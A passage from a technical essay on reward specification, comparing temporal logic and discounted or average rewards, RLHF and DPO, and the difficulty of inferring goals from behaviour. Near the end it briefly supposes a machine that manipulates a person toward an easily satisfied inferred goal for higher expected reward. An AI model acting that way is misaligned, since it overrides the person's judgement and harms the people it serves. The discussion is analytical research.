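| ¬ crash U customer | He reaches the customer and doesn't crash before then |

A formula is either true or false of an infinite run, and a policy's score is the probability that its run makes the formula true.

Suppose the courier has two routes to a customer. The slow one takes ten steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, and the quick one takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.5. If he fails, he never arrives. Under the formula ◇ customer, the slow route is better because he is more likely to arrive. Now suppose the goal is instead a reward of 1 for handing over the parcel, which he does on the step after he arrives. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the slow route is worth 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.31 and the quick one 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so he takes the quick one.

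Raising γ above about 0.937 corrects his choice, but only for these routes. At γ = 0.99, a slow route of 100 steps is worth 0.33, less than the quick route's 0.495. For any γ below 1, a slow route that is long enough will be worth less than the quick one.

A more complicated reward doesn't help. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that for some sets of states and actions, every discounted reward machine has this flaw: under some transition probabilities, a policy that maximises its reward isn't optimal for "eventually reach the goal". In their proof, the agent chooses between a direct move to the goal and a waiting room. Suppose first that the direct move always works and nobody ever leaves the waiting room. For the reward machine to be correct, the direct move must earn more discounted reward than waiting. Now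 suppose that the direct move occasionally fails, but so rarely that it keeps most of this advantage, and that the waiting room releases the agent to the goal with a small probability at each step. Waiting is now the better choice because it reaches the goal with certainty. But if the chance of release is small enough, the agent will almost always still be waiting during the early steps, which account for nearly all of the discounted reward, so the direct move still earns more.

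The argument also covers rewards that depend on the entire history, provided they are bounded. A reward that grew by a factor of 1/γ at every step would exactly cancel the discounting, but a finite reward machine cannot produce one because it has only finitely many different rewards.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a high enough γ suffices. Alur and colleagues describe several published translations that work this way, each with a parameter that has to be close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know, so in practice people choose a high value and hope it is high enough.

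### Rewarding the long-run average

An alternative is to score a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. For "eventually reach the customer", a reward machine can give 0 per step until the courier arrives and 1 per step forever after. A successful run has a long-run average of 1, however late he arrives, and an unsuccessful one has an average of 0. The two routes score 0.9 and 0.5, as they do under the formula. Swapping the two rewards expresses a safety goal, such as never crashing.

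"Return to the depot again and again" is harder to express with rewards. The obvious machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit. Suppose one policy visits every second day but has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down before the first visit, and another visits every hundredth day without fail. The first policy has the higher expected average reward, 0.495 per day compared with 0.01, but only the second satisfies the formula with certainty. Alur and colleagues prove that every machine whose only input is whether the courier is at the depot fails in some environment, because visits can continue forever yet be so rare that they hardly affect the average.

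Earlier work left open whether a designer could succeed by building a separate machine for each set of states and actions, without knowing the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that they can, for goals stated in temporal logic and for the larger class of goals that finite automata on infinite runs can recognise.

Memory is again essential in the paper's example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, the car drives forever around the same loop as a car that never visited. A reward function without memory gives both cars the same long-run average, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A machine that tracks whether the number of visits is zero, one, or more than one can give a reward only while the count is one.

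For the depot, the translation first finds a set of states in which the courier can stay forever while satisfying the formula. Suppose this set consists of home and the depot, and he can also wait at home indefinitely. If every step in the set earned a reward of 1, he could get the full average by never leaving home. The translation therefore selects one action for each state, going to the depot from home and going home from the depot, and gives the full average only to runs that from some point on take only these actions.

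The theorem guarantees that every policy with the highest average reward is also optimal for the formula, but the reverse can fail. A courier who sometimes waits a day at home before going to the depot satisfies the formula with certainty, yet his average can be below 1. The translation is therefore safe for somebody who needs one optimal policy, but it doesn't give optimal-policy equivalence or guarantee that the other policies keep their order.

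It also can't make such goals easy to learn. Suppose one engine never fails and another fails with probability 1 in 10,000 each day. Over an endless run, the second is certain to fail, so the engines score 1 and 0 on the goal "never fail". But after 1,000 days of testing the second engine, there is still a 90 per cent chance that it hasn't failed. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for all such goals within a number of trials that doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities. Discounted rewards allow this guarantee because such small risks barely change the score. With a reward of 1 per working day and γ = 0.9, the engines score 10 and 9.99. The 2024 paper shows that an agent can still learn an optimal policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems, but it can't determine in advance how long this will take.

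### Seventeen languages compared

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to state an objective. One language can express another if, in every environment, it can state every ordering of policies that the other can. Two languages are equally expressive if each can express the other. These definitions let the designer write a different specification for each environment and use the transition probabilities to do so. Equally expressive languages may therefore still have no translation of the kind that Alur and colleagues look for.

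Some very different languages are equally expressive. For example, one language can assign any number to each trajectory, while another adds up ordinary rewards and applies an arbitrary function to the total. The second can express everything the first can because the total can encode the whole trajectory. If the discount factor γ is 0.1 and each transition has its own digit from 1 to 8 as its reward, a total of 3.14… means that the agent made transition 3, then 1, then 4. The function can then map that total to the number assigned to the trajectory. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on allowing any function, including ones that no learning algorithm could handle. Another of their equivalences needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state.

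The differences between languages are more useful in practice.

| Goal | A language that can state it | A language that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal, however long it takes | Temporal logic, average reward | Discounted rewards, with or without a reward machine |
| Prefer X to Y and Y to Z | Discounted rewards, average reward | Temporal logic |
| Do something in the first few steps that has no effect later | Temporal logic, discounted rewards | Average reward |
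| Succeed with probability at least 0.5, and no credit for more | A threshold on the expected return | Any number assigned to each trajectory |
| Be as safe as possible, with speed only as a tie-breaker | A direct ranking of pairs of expected returns | Any single score for each policy |

The first row follows from continuity. In the three-state chain from earlier, suppose an agent at s1 goes on to G with probability p and otherwise turns back. If p is above 0, the agent eventually reaches G with certainty, so the formula gives all these policies a score of 1. If p is 0, the score is 0. A discounted score changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly, so if the discounted score is the same for every p above 0, it must also be the same at p = 0. It therefore can't reproduce the formula's order, even if the designer knows the environment perfectly. A discounted reward can still make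 reaching G optimal, so expressing the order is harder than expressing the best policy.

Temporal logic has the opposite weakness. When nothing is random, each policy produces one run, and a formula is either true or false of that run. A formula can therefore divide the courier's three towns into good and bad, but it can't rank all three.

The last two goals violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. With the threshold, success rates of 60 and 80 per cent are equally good. But if each applies only 70 per cent of the time, with certain failure otherwise, the overall rates are 42 and 56 per cent, and only the second meets the threshold. This violates independence. The safety goal violates continuity, since no gain in speed makes up for any loss of safety. A single score can't represent this goal because each possible level of safety would need its own interval of numbers to leave room for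 different speeds, and the number line can't hold that many separate intervals.

Subramani and colleagues find no language that is both more expressive than the others and easy to optimise. Their comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state, and they note that some results change when a policy can use the history. Later research has extended the goals that agents can pursue. For example, Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

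### Utility functions and rewards

A utility function scores a whole world, while a reward function scores each step. The post *Utility versus Reward function* shows that either can replace the other for an agent with a fixed number of steps. A world here includes everything the agent has done. Otherwise, a utility function would have to give the same score to a courier who arrived by road and one who arrived through somebody's garden.

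Going from rewards to utility is easy, because the utility of a world can be the sum of the rewards along its history. For the other direction, choose any reference policy and let V(h) be the expected utility after history h if the agent follows that policy from then on. The reward at each step is the change in V:

R(hₜ) = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁)

Over a run of N steps, everything cancels except V(h_N) − V(h₀), as in potential shaping. After the last step the agent has nothing left to decide, so V(h_N) is the expected utility of what it did. V(h₀) is the same for every policy, so it can't affect the choice between them. The reference policy can be terrible, because its values cancel out too.

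For an endless run with discounting, every bounded reward function still has an equivalent bounded utility function, but some bounded utility functions have no equivalent bounded reward function. The construction divides the reward at step t by γᵗ to offset the discount, and it works if the utility function gradually stops depending on the future. The post's counterexample is an agent with two buttons, A and B, whose utility is 1 if it presses A forever and 0 if it ever presses B. If the reference policy presses B, V is 0 after any history, because either the agent has already pressed B or the reference policy is about to. Every reward is therefore 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer A. In a three-step run, pressing A every time would earn a reward of 1 on the last step, but an endless run has no last step at which to give that reward.

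This refutes the construction for that reference policy but doesn't rule out every reward. If the reference policy always presses A instead, V is 1 until the first B and 0 afterwards. The first B then brings a reward of −1/γᵗ, which is −1 after discounting, and all other rewards are 0. The agent ranks policies as the utility function does. But the rewards are unbounded, and at γ = 0.9 the penalty for a first B after 100 steps is about 37,600.

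With the penalty capped at 1, never pressing B is still optimal, but the order of the other policies changes, because pressing B late now reduces the discounted reward less than pressing it early. No bounded reward avoids this change. An agent that presses B with a probability of one in a million at each step will press it eventually, so its utility is 0, the same as if it had pressed B at once, but its discounted reward is almost the same as that of an agent that never presses B.

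## An explicit reward model and a reward hidden in a language model

Developers of language models rarely write a reward function for good answers. Instead, they show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train on thousands of these choices. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) how to skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices. With their method, DPO, the reward is implicit in the language model's probabilities. In theory the two methods lead to the same behaviour, but in practice they often don't.

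### The best policy under a penalty

A language model is a policy that gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x), if we treat the whole answer as a single action. Both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

P = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the earlier Boltzmann model of comparisons with β = 1. The first stage of RLHF looks for the rewards that make people's actual choices most likely. The second stage maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before this training:

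E[r(x, y)] − β E[ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Here y comes from π. The penalty is 0 if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. It keeps the language model's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate. A larger β now means a stronger penalty, so 1/β corresponds to the β of the Boltzmann-rational courier.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

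where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

If we substitute this for the reward, the objective becomes

β ln Z(x) − β E[ln(π(y | x) / π*(y | x))]

The first term doesn't depend on the language model. The second is a penalty for differing from π*, and it is 0 only if π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

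Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 2 and 1, the reference model gives each half the time, and β is 1. The weights are 0.5e² ≈ 3.69 and 0.5e ≈ 1.36, so the best policy gives the better answer about 73 per cent of the time. Its score is 1.62. A policy that always gives the better answer scores 1.31, because its penalty is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

### Rewards that differ only by prompt

Rewards of 7 and 6 give the same best policy, 73 and 27 per cent, just as adding 5 to every reward left the Boltzmann-rational courier's choices unchanged. The predicted comparisons also stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards. In general, adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward changes neither the best policy nor the comparisons, so Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. The prompt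 is the starting state, so f(x) corresponds to the term −Φ(s₀) that remains after the shaping rewards for single tokens cancel.

Doubling the rewards makes the better answer more likely, as it did for the courier. Doubling β as well returns the policy to what it was, but the predicted share of people who prefer the better answer still rises from 73 to 88 per cent. Someone who has the policy can work out the reward, up to a function of the prompt, only if they also know β and the reference model.

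Rafailov and colleagues prove that each equivalence class has exactly one member of the form

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

for some policy π. To find it, subtract β ln Z(x) from any reward function in the class. In the example, ln Z is 1.62 for rewards of 2 and 1, and 6.62 for rewards of 7 and 6. Both give 0.38 and −0.62, which are the logarithms of 0.73/0.5 and 0.27/0.5. No other member of the class has this form, because adding a constant to both rewards would multiply both probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer add up to 1.

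The theorem requires β to be above 0 and the reference model to give every answer a positive probability. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the best policy does too, whatever the answer's reward, so the reward can't be recovered from that probability. The theorem also allows π to be any probability distribution, whether or not a given neural network can represent it.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

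Choices between answers to the same prompt give no information about f(x). This doesn't affect picking the best of several answers to one prompt, but it does affect comparing scores across prompts. Suppose a company sorts all its model's answers by reward to find the questions the model handles worst. The reward model gives 2 and 1 to the answers to one question, and 7 and 6 to the answers to another. A second reward model could swap these pairs of scores and fit people's choices equally well, so the data don't show which question the model handles worse. A rule that keeps only answers with a reward above 5 has the same problem.

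The implicit reward fixes f(x), but its values still can't be compared across prompts. Suppose people have also rated answers on a common scale, giving the two answers to an easy question 10 and 9 and the two answers to a hard question 2 and 1. If the reference model gives both answers to each question equal probability and β = 1, the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62 for both questions. The answer rated 9 therefore gets a lower implicit reward than the answer rated 2, because the implicit reward measures how an answer compares with the reference model's other answers to the same prompt.

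Some developers set the average reward for every prompt to 0. Treating the answers to all prompts as equally good on average is a convention too. Comparing the quality of answers to different prompts requires other data, such as ratings on a common scale.

The prompt term is also harmless only if the language model can't influence the prompt. In a conversation, each reply affects what the user asks next. If developers add up the rewards from several turns, a reply that steers the user from the question with rewards of 2 and 1 to the one with 7 and 6 gains 5, although nobody's choices favour it. Even for a single prompt, Rafailov and colleagues note that a badly chosen prompt term can make the training updates noisier without changing the best policy.

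### Training without a reward model

DPO puts the formula for the reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which is far too large to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels. For each comparison, the language model then has the loss

−ln σ(β ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

where y_w is the answer that the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected. Training raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, and it makes larger changes where the implicit reward gets the pair wrong. If people prefer the better answer 73 per cent of the time, the reference is even and β is 1, the loss is lowest when the language model gives that answer 73 per cent of the time. This is the policy that the two-stage method found.

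In the first experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. In one test, the models summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for RLHF's. For news articles, which were not in the training data, the figures were 36 and 26 per cent.

DPO drops the explicit reward model but keeps the assumptions behind it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that DPO still represents preferences by a single number per answer and relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No rewards can reproduce this cycle, and if people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. DPO and training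 with an explicit reward model then both leave the reference model unchanged, so the two methods remain equivalent even though their shared assumption fails in this case.

### When the reference model favours the worse answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods pursue the same objective only if the reference model doesn't disfavour the preferred answers too strongly. Their condition is

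ln(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

Suppose the reference model gives the better answer 10 per cent of the time, with rewards of 2 and 1 and β = 1 as before. The left side is about −2.2 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. The best policy under the penalty gives the better answer only 23 per cent of the time.

But DPO also gives 23 per cent. The implicit rewards are ln(0.23/0.1) ≈ 0.84 and ln(0.77/0.9) ≈ −0.16, which differ by 1, as the comparisons require. Yang and colleagues' condition determines whether the best policy, under either method, gives the preferred answer more often than the rejected one. It doesn't determine whether the methods agree, because their own formula for the best policy holds whether or not the condition is met.

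Their warning is still useful to anyone who expects DPO to guarantee this. The loss can fall steadily while the language model still favours the answer that people reject, as in the example between 10 and 23 per cent. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one, which changes the objective wherever the constraint has an effect.

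### When a model is too simple

The equivalence can fail if one of the models can't represent what it needs to learn. Suppose a chatbot can reply with a joke or a plain answer, and half its prompts are greetings and half are complaints. Plain answers have a reward of 0, while jokes have a reward of 4 after a greeting and −1 after a complaint, so people prefer the joke 98 per cent of the time after a greeting and 27 per cent after a complaint. The reference model gives both replies equal probability, and β is 1.

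| Model that can't tell greetings from complaints | Jokes after greetings and complaints, RLHF | Jokes after greetings and complaints, DPO | Score, RLHF | Score, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98%, 27% | 98%, 27% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Language model | 82%, 82% | 63%, 63% | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| Reward model | 63%, 63% | 98%, 27% | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Both | 63%, 63% | 63%, 63% | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score is the average true reward minus the penalty. If only the language model is too simple, RLHF still learns the correct rewards. Their average for a joke is 1.5, so RLHF reaches the best share of jokes, σ(1.5), or 82 per cent. DPO averages people's choices instead, which gives 63 per cent. This share predicts the choices best but scores lower, because it gives too little weight to how much better jokes are after greetings. If only the reward model is too simple, RLHF fails to capture the difference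 between the prompts in its first stage, and DPO scores higher.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that the first three rows hold in general, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. RLHF is at least as good as DPO when only the language model is too simple, and DPO is at least as good as RLHF when only the reward model is too simple. When both are too simple, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the language model can express implicitly, but otherwise either method can perform better.

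The paper also studies online DPO, which collects new comparisons between answers from the current language model. When the reward model and the language model are too simple in the same way, online DPO can do better than either RLHF or standard DPO. But when only the language model is too simple, online DPO doesn't always close the gap with RLHF.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on a language model with 774 million parameters, comparing RLHF with online DPO. A second model supplied the true reward for harmless answers. They restricted the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better with the true reward and the restricted language model, and DPO did better with the restricted reward model and the unrestricted language model. The experiments were small, with three runs each. In practice, developers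 have often used a reward model much smaller than the language model. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system that paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a language model of 175 billion.

### When the data run short

Even if both models can represent the right solution, they may need different amounts of data to find it. Suppose every answer has two words, and the reward is 1 if the second word is a good ending and 0 otherwise. The reference model starts with A or B equally often. It continues with a good ending 90 per cent of the time after A and 10 per cent of the time after B. With β = 1, the best policy starts with A about 68 per cent of the time, although A has no reward of its own. The reward model only needs to learn which endings are good, while the language model also has to learn that A tends to lead to them.

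Shi and colleagues prove that this can make DPO much less data-efficient. In their two-word task, an answer has d features, but only k of them affect the reward for the first word. With n comparisons, the error of an explicit reward model can be proportional to k ln d / n, while the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least proportional to d/n once n is large enough. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, k ln d is about 69, while d is 1,000. Constant factors could change this ratio, and the explicit model achieves the smaller error only with a fitting method that looks for rewards that depend on few features. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the advantage of explicit reward models over implicit ones grew as the number of comparisons fell.

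It also matters which answers people compare. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference model, and people compare only the first two, preferring answer 1 in 73 per cent of comparisons. A language model that gives the three answers with probabilities of 66, 24 and 10 per cent fits these choices, but so does one with probabilities of 7, 3 and 90 per cent. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities. An explicit reward model has to estimate the third answer's reward without any comparisons, and the estimate may be bad, but the second stage of RLHF then applies the penalty to every answer the language model gives. Yuda Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that DPO needs comparisons that cover more of the possible answers than RLHF does, because it can't otherwise keep the language model close to the reference.

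The problem gets worse if people judge each pair only once. The preferred answer has then won every comparison, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the ratio grows without limit. The language model can increase the ratio even while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. According to Yang and colleagues, other researchers found in 2024 that DPO often leads to policies that almost never give even the preferred answers.

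### Why two stages can win

Limited data alone don't explain why RLHF so often does better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a reference model, the two methods give the same policy for any data set, however small or one-sided. The proof assumes perfect training, and that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same rewards. With a reference model, it also assumes that the language model can represent the best policy. A reward model can't add information that isn't in the comparisons, so training one as a separate stage seems pointless.

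Swamy and colleagues then tried to match these conditions in an experiment on summarising Reddit posts. The reward model and the language model started from the same network and trained on the same human comparisons, but the reward model had one extra layer. For the second stage, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The researchers trained the language model on these pairs with DPO, so both methods used the same training algorithm. GPT-4o judged the results. The two-stage method won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, whether it used all the human comparisons or only a small share. A second stage also improved a language model that had already been trained with DPO on the same comparisons.

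They tested several explanations. One was that the sheer number of extra summaries made training easier, but nearly tripling the number of posts hardly improved the results. Another was that the reward model won because it made better use of varied data, in which case its advantage should disappear with narrow data. They collected comparisons only between summaries from the starting model, and the second stage still improved the DPO model. They don't claim that these factors never matter.

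The favoured explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. A simple reward can have a complicated best policy. DPO has to look for that policy directly, while the two-stage method finds a simple reward and then considers only policies that are best for simple rewards. The assumption of perfect training therefore fails, because training doesn't find equivalent goals equally easily in the two networks, even though both can represent them.

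This account predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two-word summaries, and the second stage improved the results by only about 1 percentage point. They also tried scoring summaries by the words they shared, in order, with a summary written by a person. A judge would then have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The second stage didn't help on this task. Both results fit the prediction, but the new tasks also differed from the original in other ways. Two-word summaries, for example, may leave less room for improvement.

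### How well the two kinds of reward generalise

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the rewards themselves by training explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The two kinds differed only in how they compute the reward. The explicit model uses the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and the implicit model uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The table gives the share of new comparisons that each kind ranked correctly, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

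| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same examples, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
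| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did much worse in three of the six tests, but better in one. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the implicit models were ranking the reworded answers the wrong way round.

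Razin and colleagues trace this to token probabilities. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making one way of agreeing more likely takes probability from others, especially those that would fit in the same place. Making one way of disagreeing less likely can raise the probability of the others. An explicit reward doesn't have this constraint, so raising the reward for one wording tends to raise it for wordings the network represents similarly. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model never does better than guessing on tokens that weren't in the training answers.

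This is consistent with the theorem that every class of rewards has an implicit member. The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but training a policy on some answers may not give it the right probabilities for others.

Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models rank answers badly because they have to learn to write good answers too. They used the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit models never produced a correct route, yet they ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit models. They didn't need to produce a correct route to rank well, because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed. At β = 1, raising that probability from 1 in a trillion to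 2.7 in a trillion adds 1 to the reward.

Swamy and colleagues used the difference between judging and writing to explain both why two-stage training produces better language models and why explicit reward models rank answers more accurately. The puzzle is evidence against their explanation of the ranking accuracy. It doesn't test the two-stage method itself, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may still matter for finding better policies. They leave open why the implicit models did better when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code.

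## The same conduct read as different goals

A courier may drive to X out of habit or by mistake, though a dispatcher who sees him do it will probably conclude that he wants to go there. The methods described so far infer a goal by assuming a fixed link between goal and behaviour, such as optimal choice or Boltzmann errors with a known β. Without such an assumption, the courier's behaviour fits every goal, including the opposite of his real one.

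### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair explains a policy π if

p(R) = π

Suppose the courier drives to X whenever the road to X is open, to Y if only the road to X is closed, and to Z if the roads to X and Y are both closed. Several pairs explain this policy.

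| Planner | Reward at X, Y, Z | Best town for him |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best open road | 3, 2, 0 | X |
| Takes the worst open road | −3, −2, 0 | Z |
| Takes the first open road on the list X, Y, Z, whatever the reward | 0, 0, 0 | All equal |
| Takes the best open road | 1 for the road this policy takes, 0 for the others | Wherever the policy sends him |

All four pairs predict the same choice for every set of open roads. Closing a road separated goals A and D when we knew the courier was optimal, but it can't separate these pairs. The difference matters to a dispatcher who wants to do the courier a favour, because she should send him to X if the first pair is right and to Z if the second is.

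The courier's errors don't help us tell the goals apart either. A Boltzmann-rational courier with the opposite of goal A and β = −1 drives to each town exactly as often as one with goal A and β = 1, because the two minus signs cancel.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is". They also cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy a helper chooses without knowing the reward function, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. With two towns and rewards between −1 and 1, for example, the largest loss is 2, and even a coin toss can lose 1 on average.

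### Does the simplest explanation win?

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the data, does not reliably identify the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. A program that generates any successful pair needs only a short addition to generate the policy, because it can apply the planner to the reward. Another short addition turns the policy into the third or fourth pair in the table, so these degenerate pairs are never much more complex than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward is also a short operation, so the intended pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

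Whether one pair counts as much simpler than another depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, a single symbol could stand for the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the operations just described have short programs. Even then, small differences can matter. If each extra bit halves a theory's probability, ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. A language with a shorter word for "maximise" than for "minimise" could therefore favour the intended courier over his opposite, even though nothing the courier did supports that preference.

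The rest of the argument is less secure, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the intended pair is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this informally. A full account of someone's biases contains a lot of numerical detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and may change their minds when the questions are reordered. After thousands of years of work on rationality, nobody has found a simple way to separate a person's goals from their mistakes.

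The intended pair is complex for these reasons, but so is the policy. Suppose there are 20 towns and the courier always takes his favourite open road. Listing his choice for every set of two or more open roads takes 1,048,555 entries, while ranking the towns takes 20. The shortest program for his policy therefore uses the ranking, and so does the planner that supposedly ignores it. In that case the intended pair is at least as simple as the degenerate ones, although we still can't use simplicity to distinguish it from its opposite.

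Armstrong and Mindermann's best argument is about the size of people's mistakes. The intended pair specifies how far each choice falls short of the best one, while in the degenerate pairs the shortfall is the same everywhere. If no short program can recover this information from the policy, the intended pair must be more complex than the degenerate ones. Nobody knows whether such a program exists. The long search for one is only weak evidence that it doesn't, since physicists have also spent a long time looking for laws that may turn out to be simple.

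Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a pair with an indifferent planner is still among the simplest if the measure includes running time, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would rule out the pairs in their proof, but one could get around this by combining two of them, using one in some states and the other in the rest.

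*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares the problem with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour either theory, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions but does matter when a machine tries to satisfy the preferences it infers. In the discussion below the post, one such machine infers that a coffee drinker would prefer to drink less coffee, and another infers that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake. Both can predict behaviour perfectly if each has a suitable model of human error.

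### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. For the courier, assuming that β is positive rules out the opposite goal, and knowing its value lets us determine the differences between his rewards.

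Such an assumption works only if it is roughly true. Suppose the courier would be happiest in X but usually drives to Y out of habit. A learner that assumes Boltzmann errors will infer that he prefers Y, and more data will strengthen that conclusion. The learner could also try to infer the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

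Another possibility is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely hand could beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she will, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge from his confidence that he will. In this situation the two goals are opposites. If we could read Alice's program, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low.

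But this only works if the variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and a human brain has no labels. We could watch Alice when she knows Bob's hand, but we would then have to assume that she isn't confused on that occasion. If we asked her, we would have to assume that she answers honestly and understands herself.

Mistaken assumptions are more dangerous if the machine can also change the person. Suppose it can manipulate the courier into driving to Z. Perhaps he still wants to go to X and the manipulation has overridden his judgement, or perhaps his goal was always to go to X if left alone and to Z if manipulated. If the second explanation has a probability of 1 per cent and implies a reward of 400 at Z, manipulating him is worth 0.01 × 400 = 4 on average, while leaving him alone is worth 3. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine could seek out goals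 like this because they are easy to satisfy.

### Trading beliefs against desires

Even for a perfectly rational agent, we may not be able to separate what it wants from what it believes. Let P(s) be the probability that the agent gives to state s, and u(s, x) its utility for outcome x in that state. An act f, which leads to outcome f(s) in state s, has the expected utility

Σ P(s) u(s, f(s))

Now choose any positive factor k(s) for each state, and define

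P'(s) = k(s) P(s) / N

u'(s, x) = u(s, x) / k(s)

where N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The factors cancel, so each act's new score is its old score divided by N, and every choice stays the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this problem by taking the probabilities as known.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by illness. She thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. Suppose it would be worth three times as much.

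| | He recovers | He doesn't |
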